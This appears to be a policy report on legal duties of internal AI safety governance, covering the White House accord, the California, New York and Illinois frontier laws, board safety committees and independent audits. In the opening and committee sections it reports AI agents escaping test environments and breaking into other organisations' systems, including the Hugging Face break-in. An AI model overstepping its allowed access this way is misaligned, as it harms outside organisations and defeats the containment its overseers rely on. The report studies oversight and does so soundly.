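# Can the law require AI developers to govern themselves safely? Safety committees, independent audits and board powers

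## What a legal duty of internal safety governance is

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page statement of how companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day, should oversee their own work. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for artificial intelligence, and an executive order of the same day directed federal agencies to use it.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company. The other five executives were Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

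They committed their companies to four layers of controls and audits. The wording, which The Western Journal printed at length in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), comes to this:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as its makers intend ("alignment"), during training and deployment. They cover areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they should also keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
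2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that the company fixes any fault.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who makes the same check from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of checkers, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

Recent incidents prompted the clause on hacking. Anthropic had by then reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed test incidents. In the best known incident, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, in July 2026.

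The accord has no enforcement mechanism or penalties, and it leaves open who will choose the external auditors and what standards they will apply, as NDTV Profit pointed out in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding" and likened it to a constitution, but courts can enforce a constitution against a government, whereas they cannot enforce the accord against Google. House Speaker Mike Johnson more accurately described it as a statement of principles and voluntary commitments by the industry. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but only over time, a qualification that the law firm Crowell & Moring stressed in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

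The accord also covers fewer companies than its wording suggests. The text refers to every company that trains and deploys frontier models, but only six signed. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of AMD, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and two Palantir executives attended the same White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* (2026). President Biden had already brokered voluntary safety commitments from a similar group of companies in July and September 2023.

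A legal duty of internal safety governance would let a public authority or a court enforce some part of those four layers. It would cover how a company organises its own safety oversight: who does the checking, who hears the results, and who can stop a release.

### Who answers to whom in a company

These duties are hard to understand without a few terms of company law. The rules described here are those of Delaware, whose law governs most large American companies.

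Shareholders own a company and elect its directors, who together form the board. The board has final authority over the business, but the officers (the chief executive and other senior managers) run it from day to day. The board appoints the officers and can dismiss them. One person can be both a director and an officer. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, is chair of Meta's board and its chief executive.

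A board safety committee is a smaller group of directors to whom the board assigns safety, just as boards assign executive pay or the accounts to other committees. It differs from a safety team, whose members are employees. An independent director normally has no job at the company and no significant business tie to it.

Each level of a company can generally dismiss the level below it. Officers can dismiss employees, including the head of the safety team, and the board can dismiss officers. Shareholders with a majority of the votes can dismiss directors, usually without giving a reason, though companies whose directors serve staggered terms are a common exception. Directors normally cannot expel a colleague from the board, but they can remove that colleague from a committee, or dissolve the committee, unless the law or the company's charter prevents it. A founder who is chief executive and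 holds most of the votes answers to a board whose members he can replace.

The four layers do not look equally independent of the chief executive. The first two consist of employees who work under the chief executive. The third is a contractor, whose freedom to report bad news depends a good deal on who hires and pays it. Only the fourth, the board committee, sits above the chief executive, and it is the layer on which the companies have promised least. On 3 December 2026 administration officials met the signatories and the White House announced a timetable, which CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for the internal controls by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. For the board committee,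 the White House wrote only that the companies "will aim to" have one meet by 31 January to review compliance. The softer wording may simply reflect the time it takes to find independent directors, but a statute would have had to either require the committee or leave it out.

### Three kinds of duty and three sources

Lawmakers who want a company to be safer can impose different kinds of legal duty on it. A structural mandate requires the company to have a certain body, office or division of powers inside the organisation. A disclosure mandate requires it to publish or report what it does, but lets it choose its own internal arrangements. A duty to meet a safety outcome requires a particular result and lets the company decide how to achieve it.

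Three kinds of legal duty would address models that escape their test environment in different ways. A structural mandate might give a committee of directors the power to halt the tests. A disclosure mandate would require the company to publish how it isolates its models, however well or badly it does so. An outcome duty would hold the company responsible for the escape, regardless of its committees or disclosures.

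Each kind of duty has a weakness. An inspector can verify a committee by reading its minutes, but a company can set up a committee that never objects to anything. Disclosure helps outsiders only if someone reads it and can act on it. Outcome duties target the results people care about, but they are mostly enforced after the harm has happened, which is little help when the harm is a catastrophe.

The duties can also come from three sources. A statute or agency rule binds every company in a class. A court judgment binds the parties to one dispute. A negotiated undertaking is a binding promise that one company gives a public authority in exchange for approval, a settlement or a decision not to sue. The accord somewhat resembles an undertaking, but the companies received nothing specific in return and have no enforceable obligations under it.

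Existing statutes include AI examples of all three kinds of duty. California's 2025 frontier law imposes a disclosure duty. According to the bill's official summary on CalMatters, a large developer must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its frontier models. The following sections use "safety framework" for this document, in which a developer states how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Because the developer must also implement the framework, the duty is not purely one of disclosure. Illinois also has a disclosure duty for new models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that a developer can meet it in the "system card" or "model card" that describes the model. The clearest example of a structural duty is the Illinois requirement to retain an independent auditor every year.

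The outcome example is California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, which forbids unauthorised access to computers and was not written with AI in mind. A class action over the Hugging Face break-in accuses OpenAI of violating it. The plaintiffs also argue that the agents' autonomy is not a sufficient defence, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. If they win, a court will have held an AI developer to a safety outcome, but at the end of September 2026 they had only filed a complaint. No known judgment has yet ordered an AI developer to create a safety body or publish its safety practices.

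OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware are an example of negotiated undertakings in AI. In them, the company makes promises about the structure of its safety oversight.

### The three state laws

Three states have passed general laws on frontier developers, with nearly identical thresholds. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, which are companies that train such models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) also counts the revenue of affiliates, defined as anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is controlled by the same owner. A parent company therefore cannot get under the revenue threshold by moving its training into a small subsidiary.

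| State and law | Companies covered | Signed | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | Frontier developers, with fuller duties for large ones | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| New York: Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act | Large frontier developers | December 2025, amended 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois: Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) | Frontier developers, with fuller duties for large ones | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027, with many duties from 1 January 2028 |

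The California dates come from DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), and the New York starting date comes from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois governor signed that state's act on 6 July according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), but on 7 July according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

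Commentators disagree about whether the three laws form a single standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them substantially harmonised and says they create a de facto national standard, because developers will offer the same models in all three states. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), describes an emerging patchwork. Both readings are fair. Illinois borrowed many of its core obligations from the other two states and then added the yearly audit, so the laws agree more on what companies must publish than on how they must organise themselves.

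Congress has passed no comparable law, but a bill called the FRONTIER Act is pending. According to Crowell & Moring, it includes many of the accord's principles, among them internal risk management, corporate governance and third-party evaluation.

### The case for self-policing and the case for binding rules

Trump's first argument for letting the companies police themselves is that outsiders would struggle to understand such complex models. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he told reporters after the signing. He praised the "tremendous self-policing" he had already seen. If someone uses a model for harm, he said, "we are going to nab them", and he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would do so. Huang, putting the companies' side, said, "There's no conflict between innovation, technology and safety." On this view,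 a developer that wants customers already has reasons to be careful.

A further argument is that a statute that names particular tests or controls can be out of date before it takes effect. Speaker Johnson told reporters that technological advance and "elusive" consensus had "rendered obsolete" the earlier work of a House task force, which had laid out principles and legislative solutions for AI.

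That worry applies much less to a duty to have an auditor or a committee, which can change its methods as the models change. The argument from complexity has a worse problem. The third layer of the accord depends on an outside auditor examining these models and judging whether the controls work, and an auditor who can do that for a company that volunteers can also do it for one that is legally required to allow it. The promise to catch wrongdoers fits criminals who misuse a model better than it fits a developer whose own test escapes containment. Duball noted that Trump's list left out the Federal Trade Commission, which pursues companies for deceiving the public and so may be the agency most likely to act if a signatory broke its public commitments.

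Those who want binding rules start from incentives. Alex Pascal, executive director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, told NPR that the only way to reduce the harms is legal liability, regulation and a change in "the race dynamics that are driving unsafe decision-making". A developer that spends another month testing may lose ground to a rival that does not, while the public suffers much of the harm if the model goes wrong. A promise does not change these incentives. Liability would make the developer pay for more of the harm, and regulation would slow its rival too.

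Some evidence suggests that good intentions inside a company are not enough. The New York Times, drawing on company emails, reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face break-in. It also reported that executives had pressed for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. This is one newspaper's account of one company. If it is right, people at OpenAI knew of the danger but lacked the authority to make anyone act on it, which is directly relevant to structural mandates. A committee of directors might not have listened any better, however.

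People who signed the accord, or whose companies did, have also called for law. Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have both pushed for government guardrails, and Zuckerberg described the accord as "a start". The companies also have a practical reason to prefer a statute, and Crowell & Moring touched on it. The signatories agreed to meet regularly and set common standards, which may violate antitrust law when competitors do it. Plaintiffs have already sued over an alleged agreement to "pace" AI development. Companies that merely obey the same statute face much less antitrust risk.

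Some campaigners want oversight of the government as well. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before their release. That September, a group of organisations asked the administration to publish its framework, arguing that Congress needs to see it to "codify guardrails on frontier AI" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Their point is a useful correction to both camps, because a regulator that works in private has to be taken on trust, just as a private process within a company does.

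Two questions now matter more than the dispute over tone: whether the law may impose such duties and, if so, whether they change what companies do. A state that regulates how a company's board works may conflict with the law of the state where the company is incorporated. A duty to publish also compels speech, and the Constitution limits when a state can do that. The AI statutes are too new to show whether the duties change companies' behaviour. California's has applied only since January 2026, and many of the Illinois duties begin in 2028. Most of the evidence has to come from older attempts to regulate the internal governance of private organisations, including laws that require political parties to be internally democratic.

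## Safety committees and internal oversight teams

The companies promised less about board committees than about any other layer of the White House accord. Board committees are also the easiest layer to fake, because a company can call almost any group a "safety committee".

Because a board safety committee consists of directors, Delaware law lets the board delegate some of its authority to the committee. If a board resolution grants it the power, the committee can give orders to the chief executive.

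A management safety group, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, consists of employees. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's strategy for deciding when a model is safe to release, assigns the group to judge whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. Members of such groups usually know far more about the models than any director does, but they work under the chief executive.

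An advisory panel is made up of outsiders who give advice but have no authority. Google announced an external council on AI ethics in March 2019 and dissolved it nine days later, after protests over its membership.

### Four tests of a working committee

Four tests help to tell whether a board committee can do its job:

1. Independence: its members have no stake in the decisions they check.
2. Information: they hear about problems without relying on the people who may have caused them.
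3. Resources: they have staff and a budget of their own.
4. Power: they can delay or stop a test, a training run or a release.

Northlight, an invented developer, has a safety committee of three part-time directors. One is a retired judge, another runs a software company that is among Northlight's larger customers, and the third is a computer science professor who holds Northlight share options worth several times her salary. They meet four times a year. Before each meeting, the head of safety, who reports to the chief executive, sends them sixty pages. They have no staff, and the committee's charter lets them only recommend a delay.

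Only the judge clearly passes the independence test, because a delayed model would hurt the customer's business and a successful launch would make the professor richer. All of them might still count as independent under ordinary corporate rules. The New York Stock Exchange, for example, allows payments between a listed company and a director's own firm of up to $1 million a year or 2 percent of that firm's revenue, whichever is greater.

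The committee has no independent source of information, because everything it reads comes from someone the chief executive can dismiss. It also has little time. If its three directors each give the job 150 hours a year, they have 450 hours to oversee a safety team of 100 people who work about 180,000 hours, or one hour for every 400 hours of the team's work. If the committee can only make recommendations, it also has no power to stop anything.

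Northlight could fix most of this cheaply. It could replace the customer, pay the professor a fixed fee, hire two full-time analysts who answer to the committee, and bar the chief executive from dismissing the head of safety without the committee's consent. It could also change "recommend" to "require" in the charter and let the chair order a halt between meetings. Changing the charter alone would do little, because directors who do not hear about a problem until the next quarter will not know when to use their power.

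### What AI law requires

California, New York and Illinois use the same wording to require that a large frontier developer's published safety framework cover "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". The processes include setting risk thresholds, applying safeguards and responding to incidents. The EU covers internal governance in the safety and security chapter of its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission published the code in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act.

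| Text | Duty on internal governance | Board committee | What directors must receive | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Describe how the developer "approaches" it | Not required | Employees' anonymous safety reports, every quarter | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" it | Not required | Nothing specified | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
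| Illinois SB 315 | As in California, plus a yearly outside audit that covers internal controls | Not required | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| EU code, safety chapter | Assign responsibility for risk at every level of the organisation, with resources | One accepted way to comply | Assurance that risk management is adequate | None in the code; the AI Act allows fines of 3 percent of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

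None of the state laws requires a board safety committee or names a body that must approve a release. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer's framework to describe the company's governance. A framework could meet that requirement by stating that the chief executive makes every decision after hearing from the safety team, though it would be a poor framework. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* would require a longer explanation from the same company.

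The California and Illinois acts mention directors mainly in their whistleblower provisions. A large developer must let employees who work on safety incidents report serious dangers anonymously inside the company, and it must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses a director, the developer does not share it with that director. This gives the board one source of information that management does not write, though the directors have no express duty to do anything with it.

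The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes further by requiring an outside auditor to assess a developer's internal controls, including the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" who carry out the framework. If the auditor finds that the head of safety is powerless, the company may have to publish that finding, subject to redactions, but it has no duty to give that person more power.

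New York may be able to add detail to the RAISE Act's requirements without passing another statute. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, note that the act gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The department's cybersecurity regulation already requires banks and insurers to appoint a chief information security officer, who must report in writing to the board or an equivalent body at least once a year. Nobody has yet tested whether the RAISE Act would allow a similar rule for AI developers.

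The EU code comes closest to requiring a committee. Its signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, commit to define who is responsible for systemic risk (large-scale harm from the most capable models), give those people adequate resources and promote a healthy attitude to risk. Under the code, a developer is presumed to have allocated responsibility properly if, among other things, it gives oversight to a specific committee of its supervisory board or to another suitable independent body. The executive who monitors risk management must not also run research or product development. The resources include staff, money, information and computing power, so the code covers most of what Northlight's committee lacked, except an express power to stop a release.

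But the committee is a safe harbour, so a signatory can try to show that another arrangement works equally well. Companies can also decline to sign the code, as Meta did, but they must still comply with the AI Act.

The American states had a reason for requiring companies only to describe their oversight arrangements. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that California's act lets companies design their own risk management, but makes them disclose the evidence, because they hold much of the technical expertise. A legislature that prescribes the wrong arrangement may be stuck with it for years. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, raised a related objection to the first version of her state's RAISE Act, which she said would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements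 for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

The final New York act omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million.

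Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the Californian regime "foundational but limited" and questions whether a law centred on disclosure can deal with catastrophic risk. That criticism is persuasive for internal governance. Outsiders can examine the published results of a dangerous-capability test, but they learn much less from a published organisation chart because they can't see whether anyone listens to the people on it.

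### Older laws that did require a committee

Congress has required companies to have a particular committee of the board more than once. The FDIC Improvement Act of 1991 made larger insured banks have an independent audit committee of outside directors. The accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom then led to section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which keeps a company off American stock exchanges unless its audit committee meets certain conditions:

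- Every member must be a director. Apart from directors' fees, members may not take consulting, advisory or other payments from the company, and they may not be affiliated with it.
- The committee appoints, pays and oversees the outside auditor, who reports to the committee directly.
- Employees must have a confidential, anonymous way to complain to the committee about questionable accounting.
- The committee can hire its own lawyers and advisers, and it decides how much money the company must provide for them and for the auditor.

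This arrangement does well on all four tests. The committee even has an indirect power to stop something, because it controls the auditor, and a listed company cannot file a proper annual report without an auditor's opinion.

After the financial crisis, section 165(h) of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 directed the Federal Reserve to require large listed bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, to set up a risk committee of the board. Congress raised the asset threshold from $10 billion to $50 billion in 2018. The committee oversees risk across the whole company and must include at least one person who has managed risk at a large, complex firm. The act left the number of independent directors to the Federal Reserve, whose rules require an independent chair.

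Lawmakers writing AI rules could fairly easily copy the wording of Sarbanes-Oxley or Dodd-Frank, but the enforcement would be harder to copy. Sarbanes-Oxley's audit committee rule works through stock exchanges, so it does not reach a company that stays private, and in September 2026 OpenAI was still only reported to be planning a listing. Dodd-Frank's committee rule for banks works because the Federal Reserve already sends examiners into banks and can see whether the committee functions. No American agency supervises AI developers in that way.

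### Whether those committees changed anything

Before 2002, researchers mostly had to compare companies that had chosen different arrangements for themselves. Beasley (1996), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Relation Between the Board of Director Composition and Financial Statement Fraud*, matched 75 companies that had committed accounting fraud with 75 similar companies that had not. The companies without fraud had a larger share of outside directors on their boards. Having an audit committee made no significant difference to the likelihood of fraud.

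Klein (2002), in *Audit Committee, Board of Director Characteristics, and Earnings Management*, examined 692 yearly observations of large American companies for abnormal accruals, which are accounting adjustments that the business itself does not explain and that may indicate managers are making profits look better than they are. Companies with less independent audit committees had more abnormal accruals, and the effect was strongest when outsiders were a minority of the committee. She found no meaningful extra benefit from making every member independent, which Congress later required.

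Both studies have a self-selection problem. A careful board may both appoint independent people to its audit committee and keep honest accounts. Independent committees and honest accounts would then be correlated even if the committees did nothing useful, and forcing a careless company to create such a committee would not change how it behaves.

Sarbanes-Oxley allowed a better comparison because it changed the boards of companies that had not chosen to change them. In *When Are Outside Directors Effective?*, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) used the new rules to estimate the effect of requiring companies to add outside directors. Performance improved where outsiders could easily learn about the business and worsened where information was hard to obtain. The researchers judged that difficulty partly by how many financial analysts followed a company and how accurate their forecasts were.

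The study measured financial performance, so it does not directly show how outside directors would affect safety. Still, its result is a reason to worry about putting independent generalists in charge of frontier AI, where even developers often can't predict what a new model will do.

The evidence on banks is more relevant because it concerns risk directly. In *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, Stulz, Tompkins, Williamson and colleagues (2021) found that creating a risk committee did not reduce a bank's risk on average. Many large and complex banks had set one up before the law required it. The finding fits their theory that a risk committee helps a bank take the amount of risk that suits its owners, which need not be a smaller amount. Similarly, a safety committee whose members owe their loyalty to shareholders could serve them well and still approve releases that are too dangerous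 for everyone else.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, found more encouraging results, but their evidence is mainly about employees. They scored about seventy American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. Much of the score depended on whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among its best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The experience and activity of the board's risk committee also counted. Banks with high scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it and less exposure to very large losses. Self-selection is a problem here too, because banks that are already cautious may also be the ones that pay their risk officers well. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to correct for this, but may not have removed it entirely.

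Silicon Valley Bank shows how a board committee and an internal oversight team depend on each other. The bank had a risk committee when it failed in March 2023, but it had no chief risk officer for much of 2022. The Federal Reserve's review found that management had not given the board adequate information about the bank's risks, and that the board had not held management accountable for them.

So the case for a senior, well-placed internal risk officer looks somewhat stronger than the case for a board committee alone. If the same is true for AI, the Illinois auditor's assessment of "senior personnel" may matter more than its modest wording suggests.

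### The argument for a mandatory safety committee

A supporter of mandatory committees has to defend five premises:

1. Executives under competitive pressure sometimes go ahead with a test or release that they ought to delay.
2. News of the danger would reach the committee in time.
3. The committee's members would give the danger more weight than the executives do.
4. The members would be willing to use their power against management.
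5. A committee that the law forces on a company would behave much like one that the company wanted.

If all five claims are true, a mandate would make at least some decisions safer. The claim about competitive pressure is plausible, and the New York Times described emails about OpenAI's rushed testing that are some evidence for it.

Safety committees can struggle to learn of incidents in time to act. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by the advocacy groups Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, describes the days before the attack on Hugging Face. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by its agents to a cybersecurity test, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests on 7 July. A committee that met quarterly would probably have missed all of this,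 and nobody outside the company knows whether OpenAI's own board-level committee heard of it. To have a chance of intervening, a committee would need a rule that such incidents be reported to it automatically, or a full-time official who can stop a test on its behalf.

There is some evidence that directors will use their power. The chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee testified in 2026 that the committee had formally requested two model delays without pushback. These cases therefore don't show whether the committee would insist on a delay that management opposed.

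The evidence from banks and listed companies counts against the last premise. A mandate adds little at a company that would have set up a good committee anyway, and a company that opposes the idea can fill the seats with people who never object. The mandate could make the most difference at companies between these two, which would accept a strong committee if they knew their rivals had one too. Studies of individual companies would tend to miss that benefit.

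### Independence on paper and in fact

The premise that members would weigh danger differently depends on their independence, which the law has only limited means of securing. A statute can forbid fees, jobs, share options and large contracts, but legislators would find it much harder to rule out friendship, gratitude, or a shared belief that the company must beat its competitors.

*Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) measured one of these subtler ties, the share of directors who joined the board after the chief executive took office. As that share rose, the chief executive's pay rose and their job depended less on results. Counting only the independent directors who joined before the chief executive was a better guide to how closely a board monitored than counting all of them. These findings are also correlations, but they suggest that the standard legal definition of independence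 leaves out something important by ignoring when a director joined.

OpenAI's board could count as independent under a narrow definition but not under a broader one. Sam Altman is the only director who works for the company, so the board comfortably passes a test that excludes only employees. Not For Private Gain nevertheless considers a majority of the directors entangled with OpenAI's business, for instance because they run companies that are significant customers. That is a critic's judgement, and a customer can still care about safety. A statute would have to specify which ties disqualify a director, and a strict rule would exclude many of the people who understand the technology.

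Courts can examine directors' independence in more detail than a statute can define it. In *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation* (2003), the Delaware Court of Chancery considered a committee of two Stanford professors who had investigated some of their fellow Oracle directors. The court refused to accept that the professors were independent, because the directors under investigation had close ties to Stanford. But that inquiry took place in a lawsuit, long after the events. To apply the same scrutiny before a dangerous release, a regulator would have to investigate directors' friendships, and few people would welcome that.

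A legislature can protect a safety committee's independence by changing who controls its membership. It could give members fixed terms, bar the chief executive from nominating them, or allow their dismissal only for misconduct. These protections would not guarantee that members raise concerns, but members would have less reason to fear losing their seats if they did. At a company whose founder holds most of the votes, the protections would matter more than any definition of independence, because the founder would otherwise choose every member.

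### The incentive to promise less

The state laws let a company design its own governance and then require it to follow that design. If a developer's framework requires a board committee to approve releases, releasing a model without that approval breaks the law, but the same release would be lawful under a framework that never mentioned a committee. Greenberg Traurig points out that in Illinois, a company faces legal risk where its practice departs from its published commitments. The company can reduce that risk by following its commitments more closely or by publishing fewer of them.

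Critics believe that OpenAI did the latter. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework, which Not For Private Gain calls a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. The report identifies four differences:

| Subject | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches critical capability in biology and chemistry, cyber operations or AI research | OpenAI stops further development | No such commitment |
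| Outside evaluators | OpenAI works with them to evaluate models and stress-test safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Safety Advisory Group | Judges threats, thresholds and safeguards | No such responsibility |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Largely outside its scope |

On this reading, the newer document drops some of the parts that matter most for internal oversight, including the Safety Advisory Group's defined role. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test.

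OpenAI says the two documents do different jobs. It wrote the Frontier Governance Framework specifically to comply with California's act and the EU code, and it kept the Preparedness Framework in effect. It acted on the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, when it paused some training and testing because a new model, Astra, was approaching critical cyber capability. On 18 August it announced new safeguards and said it would update that framework. If OpenAI had only wanted to escape its promises, it could have withdrawn the Preparedness Framework.

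Both accounts can be true, since a company may intend to keep the stricter promises and still prefer that no attorney general can enforce them. Some critics had already claimed that OpenAI broke California's law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, so the timing fits that explanation, but it doesn't prove anything about OpenAI's motives. The fines alone can hardly explain much caution, because a $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold. A public finding that the company broke its own safety rules could cost it much more.

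The older framework also shows how loosely a voluntary document can bind the company that wrote it. OpenAI had promised to review it at least once a year. By September 2026 it was 17 months old and did not mention that the company now had a separate nonprofit parent. The framework was supposed to set out safeguards for models with critical capabilities before any model reached that level, but OpenAI designated Astra as critical in cyber operations before it did so.

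California's act limits this kind of retreat in three ways. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Every framework must describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. And a developer may not make materially false or misleading statements, in any document, about how it manages catastrophic risk. If OpenAI told the public that it follows the Preparedness Framework while ignoring it, the attorney general could treat that as a violation, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. These rules do not stop a developer from writing a vague framework and following it.

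A legislature could set a minimum standard for internal oversight without dictating how the whole company is organized. It could require every framework to name the person or committee with authority to stop a release, and to state how quickly they must be told about a serious incident. A developer could still choose weak arrangements, but it would have to commit to them rather than say only what it "may" do.

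## Independent audits

Under the yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028, auditors will mostly check whether a developer did what the law and its own safety framework require. A developer that publishes a vague framework and follows it will therefore probably pass. Judging whether the framework is any good takes a different kind of check.

### Compliance, adequacy and the model itself

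The word "audit" is used for at least three kinds of work. In a compliance audit, an outside auditor reads records and talks to staff to check whether a developer did what the law and its own safety framework require. In an adequacy assessment, an outside assessor judges whether the framework, if followed, would keep risk acceptably low. In a model test, evaluators try to make the AI system do something dangerous or try to get around its safeguards.

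Suppose Northlight, the invented developer with the part-time safety committee, has one rule about biological weapons in its framework. Before each release, its staff give the model 200 multiple-choice questions on virology. If the model answers more than 80 percent correctly, management "will consider additional safeguards". The newest model gets 144 right, or 72 percent. Northlight records the score, publishes a summary and releases the model.

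A compliance auditor asks for the test's questions, answers and date, finds them in order, and passes Northlight. The company would also have passed if the model had scored 95 percent, provided the minutes recorded that managers had considered more safeguards and decided against them.

An adequacy assessor would fail the same framework. Multiple-choice questions measure what a model can recall, but someone trying to grow a virus mainly needs help when an experiment goes wrong, which the test doesn't measure. Nobody at Northlight can explain why the threshold is 80 percent. The staff ran the test two months before release, and the company kept training the model afterwards. If the model gets a dangerous score, the framework commits Northlight only to holding a meeting.

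Outside evaluators who test this model might find that it is useless in a laboratory. The release would then have been safe, but the framework would still be bad, and Northlight will use the same framework for its next model, which may be much more capable.

A check of procedures can miss a dangerous product, as happened with breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland audited the company's quality system for years while the company was secretly filling implants with industrial silicone. French inspectors exposed the fraud in 2010. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the devices or examine the manufacturer's business records, although it had to act on evidence that a device might break the rules. This was partly a failed compliance audit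 as well, because the manufacturer deceived its auditor, but a laboratory test of a few implants taken from the shelf could have caught the fraud.

One reason for a legislature to require only a compliance audit, even though the public cares most about adequacy, is that whether a risk is "acceptably low" is a political judgement as well as a technical one. An unelected assessor who fails a framework because it leaves a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster has decided how much risk other people should bear. The science of measuring these risks is also immature, so two competent assessors could disagree completely about adequacy, while two competent compliance auditors should at least agree about whether a test took place. But if the audit leaves out adequacy, the developer in practice decides how much risk is acceptable.

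### The Illinois duty

California nearly required audits before Illinois did. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have made developers of the largest models hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. Illinois passed its requirement with little resistance. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, that only five senators voted against it, and that it passed the House unanimously. The companies' support suggests they did not expect the audit to hurt them much, although they may also have preferred a moderate law to a stricter one later.

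The act passed by the Illinois General Assembly requires large frontier developers to "annually retain" an independent third party to audit their compliance. This duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, and the Illinois duty to have a safety framework starts on the same day as the duty to have it audited. The first audit reports may therefore not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

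The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", which includes experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. It must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, though no settled standards exist for frontier AI. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings.

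These rules leave gaps. The act does not define "financial interest". Shares would obviously count, but it is less clear whether a large consulting contract with the developer would. The act also does not limit how many years the same auditor can serve, or stop an auditor's employee from taking a job with the developer the day after signing the report. Above all, the developer chooses the auditor, so although it can't pay more for a good result, it can switch auditors the next year if the result is bad.

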